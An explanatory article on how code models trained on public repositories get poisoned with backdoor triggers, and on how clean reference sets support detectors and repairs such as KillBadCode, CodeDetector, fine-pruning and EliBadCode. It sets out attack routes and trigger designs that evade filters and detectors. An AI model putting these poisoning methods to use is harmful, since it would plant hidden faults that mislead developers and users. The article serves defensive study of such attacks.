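# Obtaining clean, trusted data for defending code models trained on public repositories

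## Why public code cannot be assumed clean

Code models are machine-learning models that read or write software. Some complete unfinished lines of code or generate whole programs on request. Others, usually smaller, do a single job, such as flagging defective functions or summarizing what a function does in one sentence. They are trained mostly on public code, much of it from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share projects in repositories, which hold each project's files and their history. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so an attacker can contribute to the training data of future models. Adding or altering training samples to make the trained model misbehave in a way the attacker chooses is called poisoning.

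Many published defences need a reference set to compare suspicious code with. This is a small body of code, with labels where the task needs them, that the defence treats as clean. The developer is assumed to have it in addition to the training corpus, which is the large, unverified body of scraped code on which the model trains. The assumption usually takes up a line or two in a paper, but meeting it may be the hardest part of the defence for a developer who has only ever had scraped code.

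### A harmless backdoor

Suppose a company trains a model to write one-line descriptions of functions. A prankster publishes 100 ordinary functions, adds a variable named "marmalade" to each, and gives them all the description "Makes tea". The company's scraper collects these along with 10,000 clean examples. After training, the model describes functions sensibly, except that it answers "Makes tea" whenever "marmalade" appears in the code. A learned fault that appears only when a particular pattern is present is called a backdoor, and the pattern that sets it off, here the variable name, is called the trigger.

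The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the prankster tries 200 new functions with "marmalade" in them and gets tea for 190, the rate is 95%. The rate needs a baseline whenever an unpoisoned model would often give the attacker's answer anyway. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 73.9% on one defect-detection test. That is 18.1 points above the rate for an unpoisoned model, which already gave the attacker's answer more than half the time.

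Now the company checks its training data. The check flags 80 of the 100 poisoned samples and 500 of the 10,000 clean ones. Its recall, the share of poisoned samples it catches, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean samples it wrongly flags, is 5%. Even with these respectable-looking rates, roughly six in seven of the flagged samples are clean, and 20 poisoned ones remain in the corpus.

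Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?*, sort backdoor triggers into three kinds: fixed triggers, which are the same in every poisoned sample; grammatical triggers, which vary at random within a pattern; and adaptive triggers, which the attacker fits to the surrounding code. None of the three changes what the program does, so a defender cannot assume a file is clean because it compiles and passes its own tests.

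### How a stranger's file gets into the corpus

Developers generally crawl popular repositories, such as those with more than 600 GitHub stars, download public benchmarks, or do both (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*). They then filter the data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual steps for web data: extract each page's main text, identify its language, apply rules of thumb about quality, and remove near-duplicates. For code, the pipeline behind StarCoder2, an openly documented code model, selects files by licence, removes near-duplicates and applies rules about syntax and structure.

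These steps are useful, but none was designed to detect poisoned code. Licence selection determines whether the developer may use a file. Near-duplicate removal would discard most copies of a poisoned file uploaded a thousand times, but it does little against a trigger spread across a few hundred otherwise unrelated functions. It can also keep a tampered file and discard the clean original, since similarity alone gives no reason to prefer the original.

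*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways poisoned code can enter training data. An attacker can create a new repository and buy stars to make it look popular enough for collectors to include. An attacker can also contribute a poisoned file to an existing project. If the project is already popular, the file will pass a popularity threshold. Finally, a developer may reuse a poisoned dataset compiled by a third party. Li and colleagues add that this dataset might be a new benchmark or an altered copy of a well-known one.

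The redistribution route has a close parallel in image datasets. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on LAION-400M and COYO-700M, two large datasets that list the web addresses of images. Some of those addresses were on domains that had since expired, and an attacker could have bought enough of these domains for about $60 to control 0.01% of either dataset without altering the list itself. A code dataset distributed as a list of addresses would presumably share this weakness, though the evidence is on images.

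### Faulty code on purpose

Some people now openly feed bad code to AI companies. In January 2026 Futurism, citing The Register, reported on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to hide links to its data in their pages. AI companies' web crawlers then follow the links and collect a practically endless supply of code with errors.

Zhang and colleagues found fabricated facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of Poison Fountain's code samples. They then ran the service's code through a reproduction of the StarCoder2 pipeline, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of raw source code from GitHub. The poisoned code passes because the filters test only the form of a file, and its form is normal. Even if every rejected sample had been defective, about 64% of the samples that passed would still be defective.

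Little of this material has been found in training data. Zhang and colleagues traced 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to three addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. Some of these documents came from crawler tarpits, which trap crawlers in mazes of generated pages, rather than from a poisoning service. One tarpit page had reached FineWeb, a released training dataset of web text. Poison Fountain works through websites, so a corpus built only from repositories would miss its output unless somebody committed it to one. Its samples are also plainly wrong and have no trigger, so they are a poor model of a careful attacker. They do show, however, that standard curation lets deliberately faulty code through at nearly the same rate as ordinary code.

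### How little poison it takes

The largest experiment on this question suggests that poison does not have to make up a fixed share of the corpus to work, so a bigger corpus may not make a small number of poisoned documents harmless. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They then mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Including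 repeats and some variations in the amount of data, they trained 72 models.

Adding 100 poisoned documents to the training data did not produce a working backdoor, but adding 250 did at every model size tested. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern for a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German and for one, introduced during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset), that made a chat model comply with harmful requests.

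None of the backdoors in the study concerned code. The researchers did not assess whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product, and they say previous findings on this are inconclusive. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviour such as backdooring code, which earlier work had found harder to achieve than gibberish. Developers of code models therefore cannot rely on 250 as a threshold.

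If a similar pattern does hold for code, though, it changes what a check on the training data has to achieve. In a corpus with 1,000 poisoned documents, a check with 80% recall would miss 200, which is between the count that failed in these experiments and the count that worked. Adding more clean code to the corpus would not help much. The developer would need a check with higher recall or a way to deal with the backdoor after training.

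### Why the usual tests come back normal

Testing the finished model will usually miss a backdoor, because developers normally measure a model on held-out examples, which are kept apart from training and almost never contain the trigger. Attackers intend the model to do well on these tests. Li and colleagues list comparable performance on clean data among an attacker's main objectives, along with reliability and being hard to spot.

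In a study mainly about spectral signatures, a statistical method of finding poisoned samples, Le and colleagues first measured how poisoning affects a code model's scores. They trained CodeBERT, a widely used code model, to summarise functions from a public dataset called CodeSearchNet. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data with each of the three kinds of trigger, giving nine scenarios, and scored the summaries with BLEU, which measures how far the wording overlaps with a human-written description. On clean test data, the unpoisoned model scored 17.50 and the poisoned ones scored between 16.89 and 17.43, so the largest relative drop was 3.49%. (The paper's text says every drop was below 1.77%, but its results table contradicts this.) The attack success rate was 100% in all nine scenarios, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

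A loss of 0.6 BLEU points is small enough to attribute to chance variation between training runs. The researchers could detect it only by comparing the poisoned model with an unpoisoned one. A developer with a single scraped corpus has no unpoisoned model to compare against and would need clean data to train one.

Lee and colleagues report that poisoned models stayed within one point of an unpoisoned model's performance on clean inputs, with poisoning rates as low as 0.1%. This held across three tasks: defect detection, clone detection (deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing) and code repair.

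The problem gets worse if the developer takes the test set from the scraped corpus, as is natural. The test set then also contains poisoned samples, and the backdoored model scores higher on those by giving the attacker's answer. Le and colleagues tested this using the same poisoning rate in the test data as in the training data. For grammatical triggers, BLEU rose by 2.86% at a poisoning rate of 1%, by 22.91% at 5% and by 46.00% at 10%. A developer comparing a clean model with a backdoored one on that test set would pick the backdoored one. The researchers note that the gap between a model's scores on clean and poisoned test data gives some indication of how heavy the poisoning is, but measuring that gap requires clean test data.

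### Where would the clean code come from?

Defences use a reference set in three ways. The first is to find poisoned samples in the corpus by comparing suspect code with code that the developer trusts. The second is to check whether a finished model has a backdoor. For example, the scanner in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) uses 20 clean prompts for each type of vulnerability. Each prompt is the start of a program, cut off just before the security-sensitive line, and should lead a model to continue with secure code. The third is to try to repair a backdoored model by training it further on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training slowly reduced the success rate of their language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been introduced.

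In experiments, researchers take a public dataset, add the poison themselves, and keep a list of what they added, so "clean" means "not poisoned by us". The scanning paper, for instance, draws the clean code for its test models from a dataset that came with CodeBreaker, an earlier paper on attacks. This is reasonable in an experiment because it lets researchers count hits and misses. But a developer has no such list, and the clean set that should expose the poison usually comes from the same public sources as the poison. The obvious places to get one are popular repositories, public benchmarks, and whatever is left of the training corpus after filtering. Li and colleagues list the first two among the places where an attacker would put poison, and Yang and colleagues say only that the third "is assumed to be purified".

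This circularity matters more when poison is common. If 1% of a corpus is poisoned, a random draw of 1,000 samples contains ten poisoned ones on average, and the chance of drawing none is about 1 in 23,000. If one sample in 100,000 is poisoned, which is still a higher rate than in the 13-billion-parameter experiment, the same draw has a 99% chance of being entirely clean. Picking at random could therefore work fairly well for a developer who worries only about rare poison placed without regard to where reference sets come from. But developers usually choose famous projects and standard benchmarks instead of picking at random, and an attacker can predict those choices.

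## Detecting poisoned code with a clean set

*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents KillBadCode, a detector that finds poisoned training samples using about 2,000 clean code snippets, which need no labels. It builds on an older software engineering finding that human-written code is repetitive enough for even a crude statistical model to predict much of it. An attacker's trigger should disturb those patterns, so a model trained on clean code should predict a poisoned snippet less well than a clean one, and its predictions should improve once the trigger is removed.

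### From clean snippets to a list of triggers

The developer first splits the clean snippets into tokens (symbols, names and pieces of names) and trains a 4-gram model on them. This model is essentially a table of counts, used to estimate how likely each token is given the three before it. Training took 1 to 14 seconds in the experiments.

Cross-entropy measures how badly such a model predicts a snippet. For a snippet s with N tokens x₁ to x_N, it is

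H(s) = −(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₃, xᵢ₋₂, xᵢ₋₁)

A high value means that the snippet departs from the patterns in the clean code. The journal version, *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), omits the 1/N from this formula, but its diagram of the method seems to include it. Without the 1/N, deleting almost any token would lower the total.

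KillBadCode then works through the suspect corpus. It deletes one token from a snippet, recomputes the cross-entropy, puts the token back and moves on to the next. If the deletion lowers the cross-entropy, the token receives the difference as a score:

δᵢ = H(s) − H(s without xᵢ)

A token whose removal raises the cross-entropy fits its surroundings and scores nothing. KillBadCode adds up the scores of each distinct token t over the whole corpus:

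Δ(t) = Σ δᵢ, over every place where xᵢ = t

The method treats the k tokens with the highest totals as triggers. It deletes every sample that contains one, because removing only the trigger would leave the attacker's wrong label in place. Sun and colleagues set k to 10 because a longer list only added false positives.

Suppose one of the "marmalade" functions from the tea example has a cross-entropy of 2.00 (the numbers here are invented). Removing "marmalade" lowers it to 1.70, so that token scores 0.30. Removing "zlib", a legitimate but unusual name, lowers it to 1.60, so "zlib" scores 0.40 and looks more suspicious in this function. But "marmalade" scores 0.30 in each of the 100 poisoned functions, for a total of 30, while "zlib" appears in only 12 functions and totals 4.8. With k = 1, KillBadCode selects "marmalade" and deletes exactly the 100 poisoned functions. With k = 2, it also selects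 "zlib" and deletes up to 11 clean ones. Sun and colleagues found the same reversal with real tokens. The ordinary token "hex" scored higher than the trigger in a single snippet but far lower over the whole dataset.

KillBadCode's list always has k entries, so the method cannot identify a corpus as clean. Even with no poison present, it would pick ten tokens and delete the samples containing them. Adding up the scores also favours tokens that occur often. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a trigger can add to its total in one snippet out of every hundred. If only one sample in 100,000 contained the trigger, its total would still have to exceed those of ordinary tokens that fit slightly badly in many places. Sun and colleagues tested rates from 1% to 50%, so it is unknown whether the method can find poison as rare as in the pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues.

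### Results on four tasks

The main experiment used public datasets for four tasks: defect detection in C (Devign, 21,854 training samples), clone detection in Java (BigCloneBench, 90,102), code search in Python (CodeSearchNet, 251,820) and code repair in Java (Bugs2Fix, 46,680). Code search means finding code that matches a written query. Sun and colleagues poisoned 1% of each training set in five ways, which makes 20 tests. Some triggers were dead code, statements that don't affect what the program does.

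KillBadCode caught every poisoned sample in all 20. Its false positive rates, in per cent, varied much more:

| Kind of trigger | Defect detection | Clone detection | Code search | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed token added to a name | 3.81 | 2.50 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| One of five tokens added to a name | 5.18 | 11.98 | 1.38 | 1.44 |
| One fixed piece of dead code | 3.03 | 2.86 | 3.10 | 1.53 |
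| Dead code that varies by a grammar | 14.88 | 12.39 | 4.69 | 2.67 |
| Renamed variable | 23.43 | 15.58 | 20.31 | 3.77 |
| Average | 10.07 | 9.06 | 6.12 | 1.99 |

The abstract gives an average false positive rate of 8.30%, but these 20 figures average 6.8%. The text also gives 10.07% as the highest rate, but that is only the highest average. With renamed variables, the method discarded almost a quarter of Devign's clean samples.

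Sun and colleagues then trained CodeBERT on the cleaned data. In defect detection, the attack success rate fell from 99.24% to 33.53%, close to the 30.82% of a model trained without poison, and accuracy hardly changed. In code repair, the attack succeeds only if the model writes one particular malicious function, which the clean model never did. The model trained on cleaned data still wrote it for 15.18% of inputs when the trigger was one of five tokens. This is hard to reconcile with 100% recall, because a model is unlikely to learn that function from data with no poisoned samples.

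An attacker who knows about the defence can choose triggers that blend in better. Sun and colleagues tried two attacks of this kind, and average recall fell to 96.48% and 94.93%. Yuan and colleagues also tested triggers that a language model wrote to suit their context, using Devign. Recall was 94.22% and the false positive rate was 23.52%. At that recall, about 13 of Devign's 219 poisoned samples would remain in the training data.

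### How many flagged samples are poisoned

As in the tea example, most of what KillBadCode flags is clean when few samples are poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 1%, Devign's 21,854 samples include about 219 poisoned ones and 21,635 clean ones. With the fixed token, KillBadCode catches all 219 and wrongly flags 824 (3.81%) of the clean samples. So 219 of the 1,043 flagged samples are poisoned, a precision of 21%.

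The paper's table gives a precision of 96.42% for this test. The authors presumably calculated it on a set with equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples, where 3.81 false alarms for every 100 correct detections would give roughly that precision. A developer with a scraped corpus should expect precision much closer to 21%, or lower if poison is rarer. The same calculation gives about 4% for renamed variables.

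Deleting all the flagged samples does little harm, since it removes only 824 good functions out of 21,635. But a reviewer trying to confirm an attack would have to read about five flagged samples for each poisoned one, or about 24 in the case of renamed variables.

Yuan and colleagues tried to reduce the false alarms. Their extended version, DetBadCode, adds two filters:

- **Label bias.** A trigger should appear mostly with the label that the attacker wants. This filter compares how often each suspicious token occurs under each label and drops tokens with no strong lean. It uses the labels in the training corpus, so the reference set still needs none.
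- **Removability.** A suffix that an attacker has added to a variable name can come off without harming the program, whereas the meaningful part of the name cannot. If none of the suspicious tokens in a snippet is removable, DetBadCode keeps the snippet.

Yuan and colleagues reran 12 of the 20 tests, on the three kinds of trigger that had caused the most trouble. Recall stayed at 100%, and the average false positive rate fell from 9.8% to 5.3%. On Devign, the false positive rate fell from 14.88% to 2.04% for dead code that varies by a grammar, but only from 23.43% to 14.41% for renamed variables. In clone detection, where they also tried each filter alone, the label bias filter accounted for most of the improvement. The other main results are the same as in the conference paper, and the abstract repeats the 8.30% figure.

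### Why the bigger models did worse

If all KillBadCode needs is a model of normal code, a developer might hope to skip the clean set and download one. Sun and colleagues tried this with CodeBERT and with CodeLlama, a large open model for code. They used Devign with the fixed token:

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram | 100% | 3.81% | 20 minutes |
| CodeBERT | 59.87% | 65.24% | 6 hours 33 minutes |
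| CodeLlama | 100% | 92.87% | 21 hours 18 minutes |

CodeLlama's perfect recall is worth little, since it came from flagging nearly everything.

The authors think the 4-gram model does this job better because it is so limited. It predicts each token from only the three before it, and the trigger never occurs in its training data, so an inserted trigger makes its predictions much worse at that point. CodeBERT and CodeLlama use the whole snippet as context, so they can still predict the rest of the code well when it contains a stray token, and removing that token makes little difference. The average scores support this explanation. With the 4-gram model, the trigger scored 0.0490 and the next token on the list 0.0039. With CodeBERT, the trigger scored 0.0009, behind several ordinary tokens.

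Another reason to be wary of using a ready-made model as the judge is that its developers also trained it on public code. That training set is huge and nobody has checked it, whereas a person could check the small clean set that the model would replace.

Detection also depends on how the code is split into tokens. Sun and colleagues split it with CodeLlama's tokenizer. When they switched to CodeBERT's, average recall on Devign fell from 100% to 8.37%. They attribute the drop to CodeBERT's coarser tokens, which can hide a short trigger inside a longer string.

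### ONION, which judges each snippet alone

KillBadCode builds on ONION, a defence that other researchers developed for ordinary text. ONION also removes one word at a time. It gives word i the score p₀ − pᵢ, where p₀ is the perplexity of the full text (the exponential of its average cross-entropy) and pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. The original ONION checks inputs to a trained model. Yang and colleagues adapted it to code by replacing its English language model with CodeGPT, which has the same architecture but was trained on source code.

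ONION differs from KillBadCode mainly in that it checks each snippet separately. Li and colleagues ran it with CodeGPT on training data in which 2% of samples were poisoned. Against renamed identifiers, rewritten constants and dead code, it caught between 47% and 58% of the poison at a precision of about 2%, the same as flagging samples at random. It did even worse when Sun and colleagues ran it with CodeLlama, flagging 63% to 80% of the clean samples and only 25% to 43% of the poisoned ones, averaged by task.

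Sun and colleagues credit KillBadCode's improvement over ONION to adding up scores across the corpus. But they also used different models, running ONION on CodeLlama and KillBadCode on the 4-gram model. KillBadCode flagged 92.87% of clean samples when it ran on CodeLlama, so adding up scores cannot be the whole explanation. The small model trained on clean code seems to matter at least as much.

### CodeDetector, which probes a trained model

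Li and colleagues' own detector, CodeDetector, uses trusted data to test how suspicious tokens affect a model. The developer first trains a model on the suspect corpus, so that it learns any backdoor the corpus contains. The developer then uses integrated gradients to score how strongly each token influenced the model's output on each sample. CodeDetector keeps the tokens that score above 0.5 on a normalized scale.

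Many of these tokens are influential for good reasons. To find the harmful ones, CodeDetector inserts each token in turn into every sample of a labelled test set and measures the model's performance again. If performance was p before and pᵢ with token i inserted, it calls the token a trigger when

(p − pᵢ) / p ≥ 0.3

and removes all training samples that contain it. If no token reaches the threshold, it declares the corpus clean, which KillBadCode cannot do.

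Li and colleagues reported that, at a poisoning rate of 2%, CodeDetector caught every poisoned sample whose trigger was a renamed identifier, a rewritten constant or dead code, with precisions of 89%, 87% and 74% respectively. When a language model wrote a new trigger for each sample, recall fell to 41% and precision to 38%.

The KillBadCode team could not reproduce this result. They wrote their own implementation because, they say, the original code was not public, although Li and colleagues state in their paper that it is. The team emailed the code's authors for help but got no reply. Yuan and colleagues report a recall of 0% on three tasks and at most 3.33% on code repair.

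CodeDetector tests tokens one at a time, which may explain its failures with long triggers. In one test, inserting a complete piece of dead code lowered the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 98.22% to zero. None of the code's tokens, inserted alone, lowered the score by much more than one point, so CodeDetector would miss this trigger.

The threshold of 0.3 may also miss triggers that work. Suppose half of the functions in a test set are defective, and a trigger makes the model classify every function as sound. A model that started at 62% accuracy, about the level in these experiments, would fall to 50%. That is a relative drop of only 0.19, which is below the threshold even though the trigger worked every time.

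Even so, I would not read the new figures as settling the matter.

The rerun also found that CodeDetector had zero recall on single-token triggers, although Sun and colleagues say that it can detect them. Some of the numbers may also be misplaced, since Yuan and colleagues give CodeDetector's false positive rates on code search as 1.11% to 20.31%, exactly the same range as KillBadCode's in their main table. A developer considering CodeDetector would first need to test it on poisoned code they made themselves.

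### What the reference set has to be like

Sun and colleagues varied the number of clean snippets from 200 to 4,000 in code repair. Recall rose and false positives fell until about 2,000 snippets, and adding more made little difference. Which snippets they drew at random also mattered little. But 2,000 snippets is about 4% of that training set, which contains only Java functions for one task, so a corpus that mixes many languages and frameworks might well need more.

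KillBadCode assumes access to clean code in the same programming language as the corpus, but that code apparently need not come from the same dataset. In a test on BigCloneBench, the false positive rate was 2.50% with clean code from BigCloneBench and 3.81% with Java code from CodeSearchNet, and recall was 100% both times. This test covers only one attack on one task, and the paper reports it inconsistently. The text says that the trigger was one of five tokens, but the main table gives a false positive rate of 11.98% for that attack and 2.50% for the attack with a fixed token.

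KillBadCode needs no labels, but CodeDetector needs a correct label for every test sample. The test sets in Li and colleagues' experiments ranged from 2,732 samples for defect detection to about 41,500 for clone detection.

KillBadCode needs a reference set that is almost perfectly clean, at least of the trigger it is meant to detect. Yuan and colleagues found that its recall fell from 100% to 0.11% when they poisoned 0.5% of the reference code. CodeDetector should cope better with a few bad samples because it measures the drop in performance over the whole test set, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

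Sun and colleagues took their clean snippets from CodeXGLUE, a public collection of benchmarks. According to Li and colleagues, CodeXGLUE also includes the datasets for defect detection, clone detection and code repair. The reference code and much of the code under test therefore came from the same collection.

KillBadCode has limits that even a perfect reference set would not fix. It examines only the code itself, so it misses triggers in comments. Yuan and colleagues also expect it to do poorly against coding-style triggers, where the attacker rewrites code in a consistent way without adding any telltale token.

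## Repairing a code model with a clean set

Once a model has learned from poison that a detector missed, cleaning the corpus does not repair it. The developer can train a new model from scratch or try to repair the old one with clean data. The simplest repair is to continue training on code the developer trusts. Fine-pruning first disables the parts of the network that stay inactive on clean code, then continues training the same way. Trigger reconstruction searches for an input that has the same effect as the attacker's trigger, then trains the model to ignore it.

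KillBadCode uses its clean snippets only as a sample of normal code. But during a repair, the model learns directly from the reference set, so any flaw in the set can end up in the model.

### Further training on clean code

To fine-tune a model on a reference set R, the developer adjusts its parameters θ to make this average as small as possible:

(1/|R|) Σ L(f(s; θ), y), over every pair (s, y) in R

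Here s is a piece of code, y is the right answer, f(s; θ) is the model's answer, and L is a penalty that grows as the answer gets worse. Samples with larger penalties tend to change the parameters θ more.

Continued training on clean data is poorly suited to removing a backdoor. Suppose the company from the tea example continues training on 1,000 clean functions. The model already describes these functions sensibly, and none of them contains "marmalade", so the training doesn't penalize the answer "Makes tea". The backdoor may still fade, but only as a side effect of other changes to the parameters. This may be why continued clean training only slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor.

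Fine-tuning a code model on clean data can leave a backdoor almost intact. In *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 12 backdoored defect-detection and clone-detection models on clean samples amounting to 10% of the training data (about 2,200 functions for Devign). The attack success rate was between 98% and 100% before fine-tuning and between 92% and 99% after. This was a control for their own repair method, EliBadCode, and used the same settings. EliBadCode updates only the model's last layer, so if the control did too, fine-tuning the whole model might have weakened the backdoors more.

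According to *CROW* (2024), fine-tuning sometimes strengthens a backdoor, especially when clean data is scarce, the training settings are poor or the model overfits to the few clean samples. CROW addresses this by adding a second term to the training objective that penalizes inconsistency inside the network. The developer sets the weight of this term and may have to raise it for backdoors that are hard to remove.

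The method needs only 100 clean samples and took less than four minutes on one GPU for each model tested. Two of these models were versions of CodeLlama, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, that had a backdoor that injected code. The paper reports that the repair neutralized the backdoor. A person could read 100 samples in a day or two, so this is one of the more attractive results for a developer with little trusted code. However, the evidence on code covers only one kind of attack.

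### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor depends partly on units of the network that do little else. Those units should stay quiet when the input is clean. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the reference set and record how active each unit is.
2. Set the weights of the least active units, typically a few per cent of them, to zero.
3. Fine-tune the model on clean data to recover the ability it lost.

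Two studies of poisoned code completion tried repairing a model with clean data, both using CodeGen, an open family of code models. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani and colleagues (2023) poisoned the 350-million-parameter version with three attacks that made it suggest a file-handling function open to path traversal, a flaw that can let outsiders read files they should not see. They then pruned 4% of the units in the model's feed-forward layers and fine-tuned it for ten passes over 10,000 clean Python files that it had not been trained on.

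An attack's success rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of ten suggestions is insecure. The repair lowered this rate from 80% to 55% for an attack that leaves the insecure code in plain sight, from 77.5% to 52.5% for one that hides it in comments and documentation, and from 55% to 25% for TrojanPuzzle, in which the insecure code never appears whole. Pruning 8% gave similar results. The repair also reduced the share of HumanEval programming problems that the models solved within 50 attempts, by 1.25 percentage points on average, to 13.21%.

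Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, had much better results with much more data. They used 20,000 clean samples to choose which units to prune and then fine-tuned on 3 GB of clean code. Their two attacks, identity-map and directional-map, both disguise the insecure code in the poisoned samples. The table gives the percentage of all suggestions that were insecure, with 4% of units pruned:

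| Attack and flaw | Trigger present, before repair | Trigger present, after repair | No trigger, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-map, path traversal | 66 | 12 | 11 |
| Identity-map, weak password hashing | 68 | 15 | 0 |
| Directional-map, path traversal | 64 | 7 | 9 |
| Directional-map, weak encryption mode | 57 | 7 | 6 |
| Directional-map, missing certificate checks | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| Directional-map, unsafe loading of data | 41 | 1 | 0 |

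After repair, about one in ten of the model's suggestions still contained the path-traversal flaw, but this happened with or without the trigger, so it was an ordinary weakness and no longer a backdoor. Only the password-hashing attack clearly survived. With its trigger present, 48% of prompts still produced at least one insecure suggestion out of ten, compared with 2% without it.

The same habit may account for some of the attacks that Aghakhani and colleagues counted as surviving. In Rubel and colleagues' repaired models, roughly a quarter of path-traversal prompts without a trigger produced an insecure suggestion within ten tries, close to the 25% left over from TrojanPuzzle. The two teams used different prompts, so one figure cannot simply be subtracted from the other.

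Even so, the amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Rubel and colleagues used 3 GB of code for the repair, as much as for the original fine-tuning. Aghakhani and colleagues had about an eighth as many clean files as their fine-tuning set contained, and trained on them repeatedly.

A developer who had 3 GB of trusted code would have little reason to repair a model like this one, because it would be simpler to fine-tune the original CodeGen on the trusted code alone, provided that CodeGen itself was clean. Fine-pruning at that scale would be more useful if the poison had entered during pretraining, because pretraining is far more expensive to repeat, but neither team tested that case.

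Rubel and colleagues call fine-pruning a viable defence against their attacks, but they compare the difficulty of finding enough clean data to that of training the model in the first place. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that the clean set has to be small enough for the developer to believe it is clean, but broad enough to represent everything the model does. These requirements conflict, and fine-pruning is especially sensitive to gaps in coverage. If the set contains no database code, the units that handle database code will look as idle as those that serve the backdoor.

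Filtering the corpus was not an easy alternative for these models. According to Aghakhani and colleagues, an earlier study of poisoned code completion by Schuster and colleagues in 2021 tested two detectors that look for unusual activity inside the model, and both had high false positive rates.

### Reconstructing the trigger

EliBadCode tackles the weakness of plain fine-tuning by putting something like the trigger into the clean data. The developer does not know the trigger and has to work it out from the model's behaviour. For a model that sorts code into classes, Sun and colleagues treat every possible label as the attacker's potential target. For each label y, they look for the short string of tokens t that most reliably pushes clean code into that class:

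t(y) = the t that minimizes the average of L(f(s ⊕ t; θ), y) over clean samples s

The symbol ⊕ means that t replaces one of the names in the code. The search changes only the string and leaves the model fixed. If one label is far easier to reach than the others, EliBadCode treats that label as the attacker's target and the string found for it as an approximation of the trigger.

CodeBERT's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, so there are more than 10²³ five-token strings, too many to try. EliBadCode first discards tokens that could not be part of a legal name in the programming language, which leaves 15,838 for Java. It then improves a random five-token string step by step, using the model's gradients (which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output) to choose promising replacements. In a test on one backdoored model, the repair failed without the vocabulary filter, and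 the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

Some inputs fool any classifier, even one without a backdoor, and the search could settle on one of those. Sun and colleagues noticed that a real trigger works almost anywhere in the code, whereas an accidental one works only in certain places. EliBadCode therefore masks each name in turn, measures how much the penalty changes, and puts the string where the change is smallest. This cut the search from 52 rounds to 25 in one test, although the repair was equally good without it. A last step removes tokens that contribute nothing, because training the model to ignore harmless tokens lowered its accuracy.

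The developer then adds the reconstructed trigger t* to some of the clean samples and changes the parameters to minimize

average of L(f(s; θ), y) over clean samples − average of L(f(s ⊕ t*; θ), y*) over samples with the trigger

where y* is the attacker's target label. The minus sign means that the model does better by *not* giving the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. Elsewhere in the paper, Sun and colleagues write that they gave these samples their correct labels, which would call for ordinary training with a plus sign. Either version pushes the model away from the attacker's answer, and either one needs correct labels for the clean samples.

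The search used 30 clean samples per class. With fewer than 20 it could not find the right trigger, and the team's server could not handle more than 30. The retraining needed more, namely clean data equal to 10% of the training set, with the reconstructed trigger in a fifth of it. Average attack success rates over three model architectures, in per cent, were:

| Kind of trigger | Defect detection, before | Defect detection, after | Clone detection, before | Clone detection, after |
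|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed function name | 99.0 | 0.9 | 100 | 4.7 |
| One fixed token added to a name | 99.8 | 2.6 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Adaptive names | 95.9 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 15.1 |

Plain fine-tuning on the same amount of clean data barely changed the results in the first two rows, so nearly all of the improvement there comes from the reconstructed trigger. Backdoors triggered by adaptive names are harder to remove, perhaps because a single string can only approximate a trigger that varies from sample to sample. The repair also worked on a one-billion-parameter version of StarCoder, reducing attack success to 2.87% in defect detection and 5.17% in clone detection.

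The abstract gives an average accuracy loss of 0.01% for the second row of defect detection, but the results table shows a fall from 63.8% to 62.6%, or 1.2 percentage points. The 0.01 was presumably a fraction, and the per cent sign was added by mistake. A loss of about one percentage point is still modest.

The repair worked less well for code search. The attack moves a malicious snippet from the middle of the search results to roughly the top 10%. After the repair, the snippet ranked at about 25%, still higher than before the attack.

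Sun and colleagues also tried a version without retraining. They removed tokens similar to the reconstructed trigger from the code that users submit, and attack success fell to 0% for the two attacks they tested. With two classes, this needs only 60 clean samples. However, the filter must stay in place permanently because the model still has its backdoor.

EliBadCode requires full access to the model's parameters and assumes that the attacker planted one backdoor with few targets. The experiments covered only triggers in names, not dead code. The method would be hard to apply to code completion, since a completion model has no short list of labels to try one by one. Aghakhani and colleagues raise the same objection to this family of defences.

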